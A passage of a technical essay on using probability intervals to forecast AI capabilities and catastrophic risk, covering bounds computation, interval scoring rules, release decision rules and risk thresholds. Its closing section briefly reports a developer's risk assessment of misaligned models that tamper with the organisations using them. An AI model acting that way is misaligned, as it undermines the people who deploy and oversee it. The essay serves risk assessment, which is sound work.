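| C, if the model has B | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| C, if the model lacks B | 0 to 0.1 |

If D again requires all three abilities, its probability is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B). The lower bound is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the upper bound is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22. For a chain of 100 abilities, the assessors would need 199 intervals instead of about 10^30 probabilities.

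Much of the precision comes from leaving out the arrow from A to C. If A might affect C directly, the same five intervals are consistent with any probability of D from 0 to 0.24. That probability is 0 if every model with both B and C lacks A. Assessors who leave out an arrow only to make the calculation possible will therefore report an interval that is too narrow, as they would if they multiplied probabilities without evidence of independence.

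Independence also makes the problem non-linear. For two abilities, it requires

P(both) × P(neither) = P(A only) × P(B only)

The condition multiplies unknowns together, so a linear program cannot include it. The average of two distributions that meet the condition may also fail to meet it, as in the earlier example of two assessors. Solvers that improve a solution in small steps can then stop at one that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, and the interval will be too narrow.

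If the assessors set each interval separately, the probability of an event depends linearly on each table entry when the others are fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur when every entry is at one end of its interval. But the number of combinations of ends also grows exponentially, and 199 intervals have 2^199 of them, or about 10^60. In the chain, the bounds for "all 100 abilities" are just the product of the lower ends and the product of the upper ends. There is usually no such simple rule for networks in which several paths lead to the same question.

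### Approximations that are too wide or too narrow

When exact bounds are impractical to compute, it matters whether the approximate interval is too wide or too narrow. Dropping a constraint can add distributions to the credal set, so the interval widens or stays the same and still contains every probability the assessments allow. Considering only some of the distributions narrows the interval or leaves it the same, so it may exclude probabilities the assessments allow. The five judgements about A, B and C from the earlier example illustrate both.

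| Distributions considered | Interval for D |
|---|---|
| All that fit the five judgements | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| All that fit when the judgement about C, given A and B, is left out | 0 to 0.10 |
| All that fit when the range for "A and B" is left out | 0 to 0.3 |
| A sample of three that fit, with P(D) at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

The second and third intervals are valid but less informative than the first. The last is wrong because it excludes values consistent with the judgements.

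Checking assessments in pairs drops some of the constraints. The program keeps a table of four probabilities for each pair of questions, instead of one distribution over all 100, and requires any two tables that share a question to agree on its probability. This takes 4,950 × 4 = 19,800 unknowns, which a linear program can handle easily. Every joint distribution produces such tables, so the resulting bounds are valid, and if no set of tables satisfies the assessments, the assessments contradict each other. But the tables can also satisfy assessments that no joint distribution satisfies, as with the three explanations for a failed task.

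Bounds from pairs can also be very loose. Suppose a failure has 100 equally probable explanations, no two of which can both be true. Each can have a probability of at most 1/100, but the tables for pairs allow 1/2. Tables for groups of three lower this limit to 1/3, and tables for groups of four lower it to 1/4, so the limit falls slowly as the groups grow. There are already 161,700 groups of three, with about 1.3 million unknowns in their tables. Adding the single constraint that the 100 probabilities total at most 1 works far better here. Assessors who know where their questions conflict can often add a few such constraints by hand.

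Sampling is easy to program, but it can produce intervals that are far too narrow, even with very large samples. Suppose assessors know nothing about ten yes-or-no questions, so the correct interval for the probability of a "yes" to the first is 0 to 1. A program draws a million distributions over the 1,024 joint outcomes, with every distribution equally likely. The probability of a "yes" to the first question is the sum of 512 of the 1,024 random probabilities, and in a sum this long the high and low values nearly cancel out. The million results would run from only about 0.42 to 0.58. With 100 questions, they would all equal 0.5 to about 14 decimal places, even though the correct interval would still be 0 to 1.

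Column generation has the same weakness if it stops early, because it has maximised the probability of D over only the listed outcomes. But the dual weights can still provide a valid bound. Suppose the largest probability of D found so far is 0.24, and the solver can show that no unlisted outcome would raise it by more than 0.03 per unit of probability moved to it. Since the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1, the upper probability of D is between 0.24 and 0.27. An evaluator who has to stop there should report 0.27 as the upper bound.

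## Scoring interval forecasts

A correctly computed interval can still rest on poor judgements, so readers need a way to check forecasters against what happens. The standard method for single probabilities does not apply to intervals, and each replacement works only under certain conditions.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score, the best-known example, is the squared distance between them:

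penalty = (x − r)²

Here r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A score is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

Suppose a forecaster gives D a probability of 0.3. The expected penalty for reporting r is

0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.3)²

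A forecaster who believes D has probability 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21 when reporting 0.3, 0.25 when reporting 0.1 and 0.30 when reporting 0. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, point out that the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration, though it looks reasonable. In this example its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4r, where r is the reported probability, so the forecaster does best by reporting that D is impossible.

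De Finetti came to prefer scores to bets because a person can name a false price for strategic reasons. Someone who values a ticket at 0.5 but expects the other party to value it at 0.75 may announce 0.7. The Brier score involves no other party, and it also penalises incoherence. A forecaster who gives D a probability of 0.6 and "not D" a probability of 0.7 could lower the total penalty by 0.045 by changing them to 0.45 and 0.55, whether or not D is true.

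### No single number works for intervals

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011; journal version 2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. A score is continuous if a small change in the interval makes only a small change in the penalty.

One way to score an interval from L to U is to apply the Brier score to whichever end is closer to the outcome, so that the penalty is (1 − U)² if D is true and L² if it is false. A forecaster who always reports 0 to 1 then gets a perfect score. Adding a penalty of c for each unit of width, c × (U − L), prevents this.

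For an interval from a to 1 − a, the total is a² + c × (1 − 2a), whether or not D is true:

| Report | c = 1 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With c = 1, a forecaster whose honest interval is 0.25 to 0.75 can cut the penalty from 0.56 to 0.25 by claiming an exact 0.5. With c = 0.1, a forecaster whose honest probability is exactly 0.5 can cut the penalty from 0.25 to 0.09 by pretending to be unsure. Changing c only changes which interval minimizes the penalty for everyone in the table.

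*Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, gives a short version of the general proof. Suppose two different intervals get the same penalty if D is true. If D is false, one of them must do at least as well as the other, so a forecaster who holds the other has no reason to prefer reporting it. A strictly proper score must therefore give every interval a different penalty when D is true.

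A continuous score cannot give every interval a different penalty. For example, the interval 0.1 to 0.5 can be changed gradually into 0.3 to 0.8 by raising the upper end first, passing through 0.1 to 0.8, or the lower end first, passing through 0.3 to 0.5. Along each route the penalty takes every value between its starting and final values, so some interval on one route must have the same penalty as a different interval on the other. This problem does not arise with single probabilities, because there is only one route between two forecasts.

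Allowing infinite penalties or a few jumps does not help. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that a strictly proper score would have to jump somewhere within every range of intervals, however small.

### Accuracy and the width of an interval

The theorem matters to philosophers who hold that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Joyce defends both this view and imprecise belief. He also holds that rational people must regard their own state of belief as the only rational one by the standard of accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that this last requirement should be dropped, and that people need only regard their own beliefs as rational, without ruling out all others.

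They also prove that any accuracy score meeting certain plausible conditions gives an interval the same score as some single probability inside it. If the score uses the midpoint, for example, an interval from 0 to 1 is as accurate as an exact 0.5, whatever happens. Joyce prefers to deny that one number can measure the accuracy of an imprecise belief. They reply that his reasoning would also rule out a single accuracy score for someone with exact beliefs about several questions, since that person may be accurate about Seattle's weather and wrong about German geography.

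On their view, an interval's width reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. A historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops has better evidence than someone who assumes that every nineteenth-century president did, but is no more accurate about Arthur. The same seems true of capability forecasts. Whether an interval of 0.02 to 0.10 is suitably wide for D depends on the tests and judgements behind it, so readers have to examine those directly.

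### Ways around the theorem

Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid their own result by using two penalties, one for each end of the interval. The penalty for the lower end is (1 − L)² if the event occurs and 1 + L² if it does not. The added 1 always makes non-occurrence the worse outcome. A forecaster who judges each report by its highest expected penalty will therefore use the lowest probability in their interval, and the squared terms make that probability the best L to report. A mirror-image penalty does the same for the upper end.

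Adding the two penalties together would recreate the problem, since the interval from 0 to 1 would receive a penalty of 2 and an exact 0.5 only 1.5. Instead, one penalty ranks the reports and the other only breaks ties. This is strictly proper for forecasters who follow the worst-case rule, or who first discard every report that is not best under any distribution in their set. The order of the penalties doesn't affect the incentive to report honestly, but it does affect comparisons between forecasters. If two forecasters' penalties differ even slightly on the end that comes first, the penalty for the other end is ignored.

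Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, keeps a single continuous score and gives up strict propriety. The score counts two kinds of error, accepting bets that lose and passing up bets that would have paid. Suppose tickets on D are on offer at every price from 0 to 1. A simple version of the score is

λ(1 − U)² + γ(1 − L)² if D is true

λL² + γU² if D is false

where λ is the weight on accepted losses and γ the weight on missed gains. If λ is three times γ, a forecaster with an exact probability of 0.5 does best by reporting 0.25 to 0.75. If it is 7/3 times γ, no other report beats 0.02 to 0.10 in both cases. Each interval that excludes 0 and 1 can thus be protected by some choice of weights, but those weights expose intervals of other widths.

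Konek wants a similar guarantee for more complicated problems, and gives a construction for three possible outcomes that depends partly on two unproved conjectures. Konek also argues that misreporting can be useful. If experts are so afraid of error that their intervals are too wide to act on, a score that rewards reporting somewhat narrower ones may draw more information from them. This works only if the person choosing the weights knows whether the experts' intervals tend to be too wide or too narrow.

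In a third approach, from *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024), the user of the forecast chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and the forecaster's penalty is the resulting loss. Suppose that delaying a release carries a loss of 1, that releasing carries a loss of 5 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and that the rate of harm varies between 0.02 and 0.10 across groups of releases. An honest interval of 0.02 to 0.10 leads the user to release, with an average loss of 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 in the worst group. No report can improve on this, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because exact forecasts of 0.02 or 0.06 also lead to release and do equally well.

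The interval is more useful when the forecaster does not know the user's losses. If harm is a loss of 15 and delay is a loss of 1, a user given the interval chooses to delay and loses 1, whereas a user given an exact forecast of 0.06 chooses to release and loses 1.5 in the worst group. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any forecast that differs from the honest set in more than a technical sense, some loss function makes the honest set strictly better.

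In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) obtain strict propriety by randomizing how the user turns the interval into a single probability. The user takes a weighted average of the interval's ends, drawing the weight at random after the forecaster reports. The forecaster knows only how likely each weight is, and receives a share of the user's gain. For an interval of 0.02 to 0.10, the user could end up with any probability in that range. A forecaster who falsely reports exactly 0.06 gives the user the right probability for only one of the possible weights.

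This incentive requires that the user could draw any weight and has a unique best action for every distribution. A choice between release and delay isn't enough, because all probabilities on the same side of the threshold lead to the same action. The forecaster must also judge their own prospects with whatever weight the user draws. A forecaster who privately settles on 0.06 for all purposes would do best to report 0.06. The incentive may also be small. If the user's loss is the Brier score and all weights are equally likely, replacing the interval 0.02–0.10 with 0.06 raises the expected penalty by only about 0.0005.

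One can also keep an ordinary proper score and ask which single forecasts a person would be willing to make. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that the answer depends on the person's decision rule. If they accept any forecast that is best under at least one of their distributions, the acceptable forecasts match their set exactly. But a person who follows the worst-case rule under the Brier score makes only one forecast, which is 0.5 if their interval contains it and otherwise the end nearest to 0.5. Someone with the interval 0.02 to 0.10 would forecast 0.10, which doesn't reveal the lower end.

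### Intervals that the theorem does not cover

Weather services often announce a chance of rain as a range, such as 10–20%, and strictly proper scores exist for such forecasts. Mitchell and Ferro assume that the forecaster has one exact probability and must choose from a list of ranges fixed in advance. The chosen range is only a rounded version of that probability, so the forecaster has no range of their own whose width they could misreport.

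To build such a score, start with the lowest range. For each boundary b that the forecaster crosses on the way up, add b to the penalty if the event does not occur and subtract 1 − b if it does. Moving up then changes the expected penalty by b − q, where q is the forecaster's probability, so it pays exactly when q is above the boundary. With boundaries at 0.05 and 0.2, one such score is:

| Reported range | Penalty if the event occurs | Penalty if it does not |
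|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

A forecaster with q = 0.1 expects penalties of 0.175, 0.125 and 0.225 for the bottom, middle and top ranges, so they choose the middle one. Applying the Brier score to midpoints is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. With these ranges, a forecaster with q = 0.3 would choose the middle range even though 0.3 lies in the top one, because 0.3 is closer to the middle range's midpoint (0.125) than to the top range's (0.6).

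Risk assessors who use likelihood bands could adopt this kind of score if each has a single probability in mind. The theorem still applies to an assessor whose honest opinion is a range of 0.02 to 0.10, which fits into neither of the two lower bands.

Konek describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States scored ranges for measurable quantities, such as weekly deaths. Each range's score was its width plus a penalty if it missed the true value. For a 90% range, the penalty was 20 times the distance by which it missed. This method works because the number of deaths eventually becomes known. It can't score a range for the probability of D, because people later observe only whether D is true.

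### Calibration

Single-probability forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 0.1 happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other values. The obvious way to extend this to intervals is to require that events given 0.02 to 0.10 happen between 2% and 10% of the time. A forecaster who always reports 0 to 1 passes this test, so the record also has to include the widths of the intervals.

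Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration through the user's losses instead. Imagine that the forecaster insures the user, at a price equal to the highest expected loss under the forecast. The forecast is calibrated if

largest average of (actual loss − price) = 0

where "largest" means in the worst of the distributions that the data come from. If the result is below zero, the forecast is merely cautious. If it is above zero, the forecaster has promised too little loss and would eventually go bankrupt. A stricter version applies the test separately to the cases in which the forecast recommended each action.

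The best-scoring precise forecast is also calibrated, but the best-scoring interval forecast may not be. In the example where harm costs 5, an exact forecast of 0.02 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.10 both lead to release, so they have the same score. But the exact forecast implies an expected loss of 0.1, although the expected loss in the worst group is 0.5, while the interval implies an expected loss of at most 0.5. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that this conflict between score and calibration can also affect the forecast that is optimal under their theory. The generalised Bayes rule always gives a calibrated forecast, but the forecast can lead to worse actions because it is cautious.

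They saw the same conflict in US census data. The task was to predict whether a person had a job, with each of the 50 states as a separate group. For the interval forecast, they trained one model per state and took the range of the models' probabilities. They compared it with single-probability models trained to do well in the worst state, using four loss functions that weighted the two kinds of mistake differently. On new data, the single-probability model trained for the relevant loss always had the lowest penalty, between 5% and 17% below the interval forecast's. But the interval forecast almost never understated the loss to come, while the single-probability models sometimes understated it badly. The second result seems more important for a safety decision.

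### Intervals stated by language models

Language models can state lower and upper probabilities when asked. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of several question sets and repeated each experiment five times. They prompted each model for the smallest probability it considered plausible for each candidate answer and the largest it considered defensible. If the lower probabilities added up to more than 1, the program prompted the model again. The uncertainty score was 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities.

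The figures below show how well this score separates wrong answers from right ones. Each is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column uses the spread of probabilities across five runs of the same model. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and the other two sets contain open questions with one right answer.

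| Model and questions | Single stated confidence | Stated interval | Spread over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

Stated intervals improved Gemini's results by four to five points in every set but made little difference for GPT-5, whose results changed about as much as they varied between repeats.

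Results were clearer on a puzzle with controlled difficulty, in which GPT-5 mini had to work out a rule for scrambling letters from examples. Some examples contained random lower-case letters. As the number of examples rose to 80, the model's errors and interval score both fell, but its single stated confidence did not improve. Adding more random letters, which no amount of knowledge could predict, raised the single-number uncertainty but barely changed the interval score. The intervals therefore seemed to track missing knowledge separately from chance.

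These results do not show that the intervals are calibrated. If a model halved all its lower probabilities, every figure for stated intervals in the table would stay the same, because the order of the uncertainty scores would not change. The score also ignores the upper probabilities, which matter most in a forecast of danger. The questions had known answers, so the results offer little support for automated risk forecasts about events that have not happened.

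### Events that are rare or have never occurred

A single outcome cannot refute a probability interval such as 0.001 to 0.01. If the harm does not occur, the Brier score is best for whoever gave the lowest probability, even if they carelessly said zero. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent cases without harm to show that even a probability of 0.01 was too high, and there are not that many forecasts of catastrophe.

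Larger collections of less extreme forecasts can be checked. Suppose a team gives 40 events a probability of 0.02 to 0.10 each. The expected number of occurrences is then between 0.8 and 4, whether or not the events are independent. If 12 occur, the team's intervals look too low. If the intervals were right and the events independent, the chance of 12 or more would be at most about 0.0004. But if the events may share a cause, that chance could be as high as 1/3, because the occurrences could all come together. Forty forecasts about one model may therefore be weaker evidence of a team's skill than ten about unrelated models.

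The capability event D is hard to score, even if it isn't rare, because failed tests never rule it out. The only outcome a scorer could justify recording is "yes". A proxy event used in place of D should have a date and a procedure that settle whether it occurred. For example, forecasters could give an interval for the probability that a named evaluator will see the model complete The Last Ones at least once in ten runs, with a stated token budget.

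Several other proxies would test particular judgements behind an interval for D:

- Before evaluators run a random sample of skipped tasks, forecasters state bounds on how many the model will solve.
- Forecasters who have a range for A and another for B state one for "A and B", and an end-to-end test then checks their view of the dependence.
- Forecasters assess a mixture of ordinary models and reference models with a hidden capability, without knowing which is which. Here the builders know the true answer, including when it is "no".

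For the risk event R, the nearest proxies are smaller harms of the same kind, such as attacks that cause a million dollars of damage instead of a billion. These happen more often, but they may have different causes, and defenders may respond to them in ways that make the larger harm less likely. A good record on capability proxies supports a forecaster's figures for P(D) but gives almost no support to their figure for P(R | D).

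## Deciding when the interval contains the threshold

Even an interval from a forecaster with a good record can leave a decision open. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release the model in the three-ability example, where the five judgements put D between 0.02 and 0.10. Release brings a benefit of 50 and, if D holds, a loss of 1,000. Holding the model back brings 0. The expected value of release is

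50 − 1,000 × P(D)

The expected value of release is zero when P(D) is 0.05, so release is worthwhile only if the probability is lower than that. Over the interval, the expected value falls from +30 at 0.02 to −50 at 0.10.

The same interval would settle the decision if the stakes were different. If the loss were 5,000, the threshold would be 0.01 and the developer should hold back, while a loss of 400 would put the threshold at 0.125 and the developer should release. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls inside the interval, and the decision depends on the rule the developer follows.

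### Four rules, one decision

| Rule | Value of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −50 | Hold back |
| Mix with weight w on the worst case | −50w + 30(1 − w) | Release only if w is at most 0.375 |
| E-admissibility | Positive under some distributions, negative under others | Either |
| Midpoint | −10, using a probability of 0.06 | Hold back |

Under the worst-case rule, a person picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Under the weighted mix, or Hurwicz's rule, they pick the option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. The weight w reflects how cautious the person is and does not measure the evidence for D. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Under the midpoint rule, the person treats the centre of the interval as an exact probability.

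*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several such rules on one numerical example. One of them, maximality, rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution. It agrees with E-admissibility when there are two options but can differ when there are three. Suppose the developer could also make a limited release, with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 250 if D holds. Full release is better than limited release if P(D) is below about 0.053, and holding back is better than limited release if P(D) is above 0.04. Limited release is therefore never best, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because neither full release nor holding back is better than it over the whole interval.

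The midpoint rule is simple, but it can assign probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose exactly one of three explanations for a failed test is true and nobody knows which. Each has an interval of 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 0.5, so the midpoints add up to 1.5. If a ticket for each explanation paid 1 if that explanation were true, someone who used the rule to judge the tickets one at a time would pay 0.45 for each, or 1.35 in total, to receive exactly 1. The rule's critics at first missed this flaw. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) withdrew an earlier statement that people who follow the rule bet as if they had exact probabilities, after Sarah Moss found a counterexample.

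### Choosing the next test

Suppose a further test lowered the upper probability of D to 0.04. The expected value of release would then lie between +10 and +30, and the developer would release under all four rules. If the test instead raised the lower probability above 0.05, the developer would hold back under all four. But a developer who follows the worst-case rule is already holding back, so only a test that might lower the upper probability can change that developer's decision.

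To rank the evaluations they might run next, developers can add a possible finding from each one to the assessments, recompute the interval and check whether the decision changes.

| Possible finding | Interval for D | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|
| C has a probability of 0.44 to 0.46 | 0.02 to 0.10 | −50 to +30 |
| C has a probability of at most 0.6, given A and B | 0.02 to 0.06 | −10 to +30 |
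| "A and B" has a probability of at most 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −10 to +30 |
| C at most 0.6 given A and B, and "A and B" at most 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.036 | +14 to +30 |

Neither the second finding nor the third would settle the case without the other. A developer who judged the value of each test separately might therefore run neither, even though the two together could justify release.

The ranking also depends on how likely the useful finding is. Suppose the developer judges that a test has at least an even chance of lowering the upper probability to 0.04. Running the test and releasing only after that result has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 10 = 5 under every distribution, so the test is worth at least 5 to a developer who would otherwise hold back.

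Under the worst-case rule, some tests have negative value, such as the reversible test, whose result a forecaster would pay not to hear. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain such cases by treating the credal set as a committee. With the reversible test, one member is sure the result is correct and another is sure it is reversed. Each would want to hear the result if deciding alone, but each expects the committee to disagree and decline a ticket that looked good before the test.

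Bradley and Steele prove that maximality sometimes permits a person to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. These cases depend on dilation, so a developer can make them less likely by first measuring a test's error rates on reference models.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no acceptable decision rule for intervals exists, and that perfectly rational people therefore have exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets, restated here for D. Someone with the interval 0.02 to 0.10 is offered 8 to sell a ticket that pays 100 if D is true. Right afterwards, they can buy an identical ticket for 5. They know about both offers in advance, learn nothing about D in between and care only about money. Making both trades gains them 3 whether or not D is true. But the sale has an expected loss of 2 if the probability of D is 0.10, and the purchase has an expected loss of 3 if it is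 0.02.

The main premise is that a rational person will make at least one of the trades. Anyone with an exact probability will, because they would refuse the sale only if that probability were above 0.08 and the purchase only if it were below 0.05. E-admissibility violates the premise because it permits refusing each trade in turn. Elga admits he has no further argument for the premise and asks readers to imagine someone refusing the certain gain. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that this asks too much of sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that the same reasoning would prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Refusing both trades after seeing both prices still looks like a mistake, but the reply is more convincing when the second offer comes as a surprise.

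Elga also requires that a rule not reduce the interval to one exact price, which excludes the midpoint rule. If the evidence cannot determine an exact probability for D, it would be odd for it to determine that a ticket is worth exactly 6. A defender of midpoints could answer that any decision needs some cut-off, but would then have little reason to object to exact probabilities.

The remaining premise is that refused offers do not matter. When the chance to buy arrives, someone who refused the sale faces the same possible gains and losses as someone who never had the chance to sell, so rationality must allow both the same choices. This excludes a rule that anyone who refuses the sale must plan to buy and then keep to the plan. Edward McClennen and other defenders of "resolute choice" rejected this premise because people who keep to their plans can do better by their own standards. Elga answers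 that a person who doesn't mind breaking a plan has no reason to keep it. That may be true of an imaginary bettor, but a developer usually loses something by breaking a published commitment.

The worst-case rule satisfies all three premises, so the conclusion does not follow even if we grant them. Someone who has sold the ticket for 8 will buy the other for 5, because doing both guarantees a gain of 3, while making only the sale risks an expected loss of 2. Someone who has refused the sale will also refuse the purchase and gain nothing. A person who looks ahead therefore compares 3 with 0 and makes both trades. Elga conceded this in 2012, but pointed out that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid information. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the rule passes for any interval if the person is certain of choosing rationally later, and that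 E-admissibility and maximality fail even then.

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to defend permissive rules against Elga's argument. Under Sud's rule, a person should make the first trade because, whatever they do next, the whole sequence will be best under some distribution in their set. Sud then constructs a more elaborate series of bets that this rule does not handle, and concludes that Elga's argument can be repaired.

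Looking ahead requires people to predict their own choices. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that they can. Someone who puts the probability of rain between 0.1 and 0.8 may accept a bet at 0.45 on a whim and refuse the same bet five minutes later. If such instability is typical of imprecise belief, a person deciding on the first trade cannot know what they will do about the second. This is a good objection to the worst-case rule as a description of ordinary people, but a weaker one when an organisation must follow a written rule.

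A newer argument also assumes that people can foresee their own preferences, but not that they expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider someone who would rather bet on a fair coin than on one of unknown bias, whether the bet is on heads or on tails. As in White's example, the person then learns only whether the two tosses matched. If the tosses matched, a ticket on the fair coin pays exactly when the same ticket on the other coin does, so both preferences disappear. If the tosses differed, "fair coin heads" pays exactly when "other coin tails" does, and "fair coin tails" exactly when "other coin heads" does. The person can't still prefer the fair coin for both heads and tails, because that would mean preferring each of two tickets to the other. They can therefore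 foresee that they will lose at least one of their original preferences whichever answer they get.

Elga and Gustafsson argue that such a person can be led to give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free. Their result applies to people who can rank every pair of options, including those who follow the worst-case rule or a weighted mix. The worst-case rule therefore faces this objection even if the two-bets argument doesn't apply to it. For a developer, the lesson of both arguments is to evaluate a planned series of tests and releases as a whole, because a rule that looks sensible at each step can waste money over several steps.

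### Does the worst-case rule block every release?

Under the worst-case rule, a developer releases a model only if the upper probability of D is below the benefit divided by the loss. One could object that no model would ever pass, since failed tests alone don't set a firm upper limit on the probability of D. If the assessors allow even 1% for untested conditions, the rule blocks any release whose possible loss is more than 100 times its benefit, however many tests the model fails.

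Part of this caution comes from the stakes. If the loss is a million times the benefit, an exact probability of one in 100,000 also rules out release. The objection has more force where the upper end is high only because evaluations are missing. The remedy then is to run them or to change the options. A limited release with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 80 if D holds has an expected value between +2 and +8.4, so under the worst-case rule the developer would choose it over holding back. The rule also applies to the harms of delay. If holding back caused a loss of 60, perhaps because defenders had to work without the model, the developer would choose full release over holding back, since its worst case is −50.

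Experiments in machine learning suggest that worst-case rules need not sacrifice much. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose credal set for each new case is small if the training data contain many similar cases and large if they contain few. Combined with a worst-case rule that counts only losses above a threshold, the system reliably avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning tasks and gave up little average performance. But plentiful data can keep most of the sets small in such tasks. Developers deciding on a release have few comparable cases, so they are likely to give up more by being cautious.

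### Choosing the convenient end

The opposite worry is that developers will use whichever end of the interval suits them. E-admissibility allows the developer in the example to release or not, and a developer that earns money from releases will probably release every time. The weighted mix can be abused in the same way, because someone who sets the weight after seeing the interval can justify either decision. Release is worth +2 with w = 0.35 and −2 with w = 0.40.

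In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people who must choose between options they cannot compare may reverse their choice when the same options come up again. A release committee without a fixed rule could do the same in good faith, and outsiders would have trouble telling its inconsistency from bias.

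A developer can also change the interval. Adding the untested assumption that A, B and C are independent would narrow the interval from 0.02–0.10 to 0.03–0.05. The worst case for release would rise from −50 to 0, and even the most cautious rule would no longer forbid release. The developer should therefore commit to the rule, the weight and the permitted assumptions before the results arrive, preferably with the agreement of someone who does not profit from the release. Requiring a point estimate would make the problem worse, because a developer could report 0.04 and readers would not know that 0.10 fitted the evidence equally well.

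### Numerical risk thresholds

Several proposals would have developers or regulators set the acceptable level of risk in advance. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues use a limit on expected harm of a billion dollars a year. A threshold used with intervals has to specify which end must satisfy it. Requiring the upper probability to be below 1% puts the burden of proof on the developer, while requiring only that the lower probability not exceed 1% puts it on whoever wants to stop the release. If the rule is only that "the probability" must be below 1%, the decision is left open whenever the interval contains 1%.

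Such thresholds usually concern the risk event R, whose interval is often wider in proportion than the one for D. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.001 if the model lacks the capability and between 0.02 and 0.5 if it has it. With D between 0.02 and 0.10, the law of total probability gives

lower: 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0014

upper: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.90 ≈ 0.051

The interval contains the 1% threshold, and lowering the upper probability of D to 0.04 is no longer enough to settle the case, because the upper probability of R is still about 0.021. Even if further tests showed that the probability of D was exactly 0.02, the upper probability of R would be about 0.011, still above the threshold. Stronger safeguards could bring it below 1% without new evidence about D. If the developer could show that they keep the probability of harm, given D, to at most 0.09, the upper probability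 of R would fall to 0.0099.

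## What developers and auditors report, and how to report an interval

A risk threshold of 1% is useful only if someone publishes a figure to compare with it. Anthropic regularly assesses the catastrophic risk from its own models and states its overall conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low". Some research groups publish numbers, but their ranges are not lower and upper probabilities.

### Ratings in words

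Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The report covers misaligned models that tamper with the organisations using them, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic's separate report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk could rise without a change in the rating.

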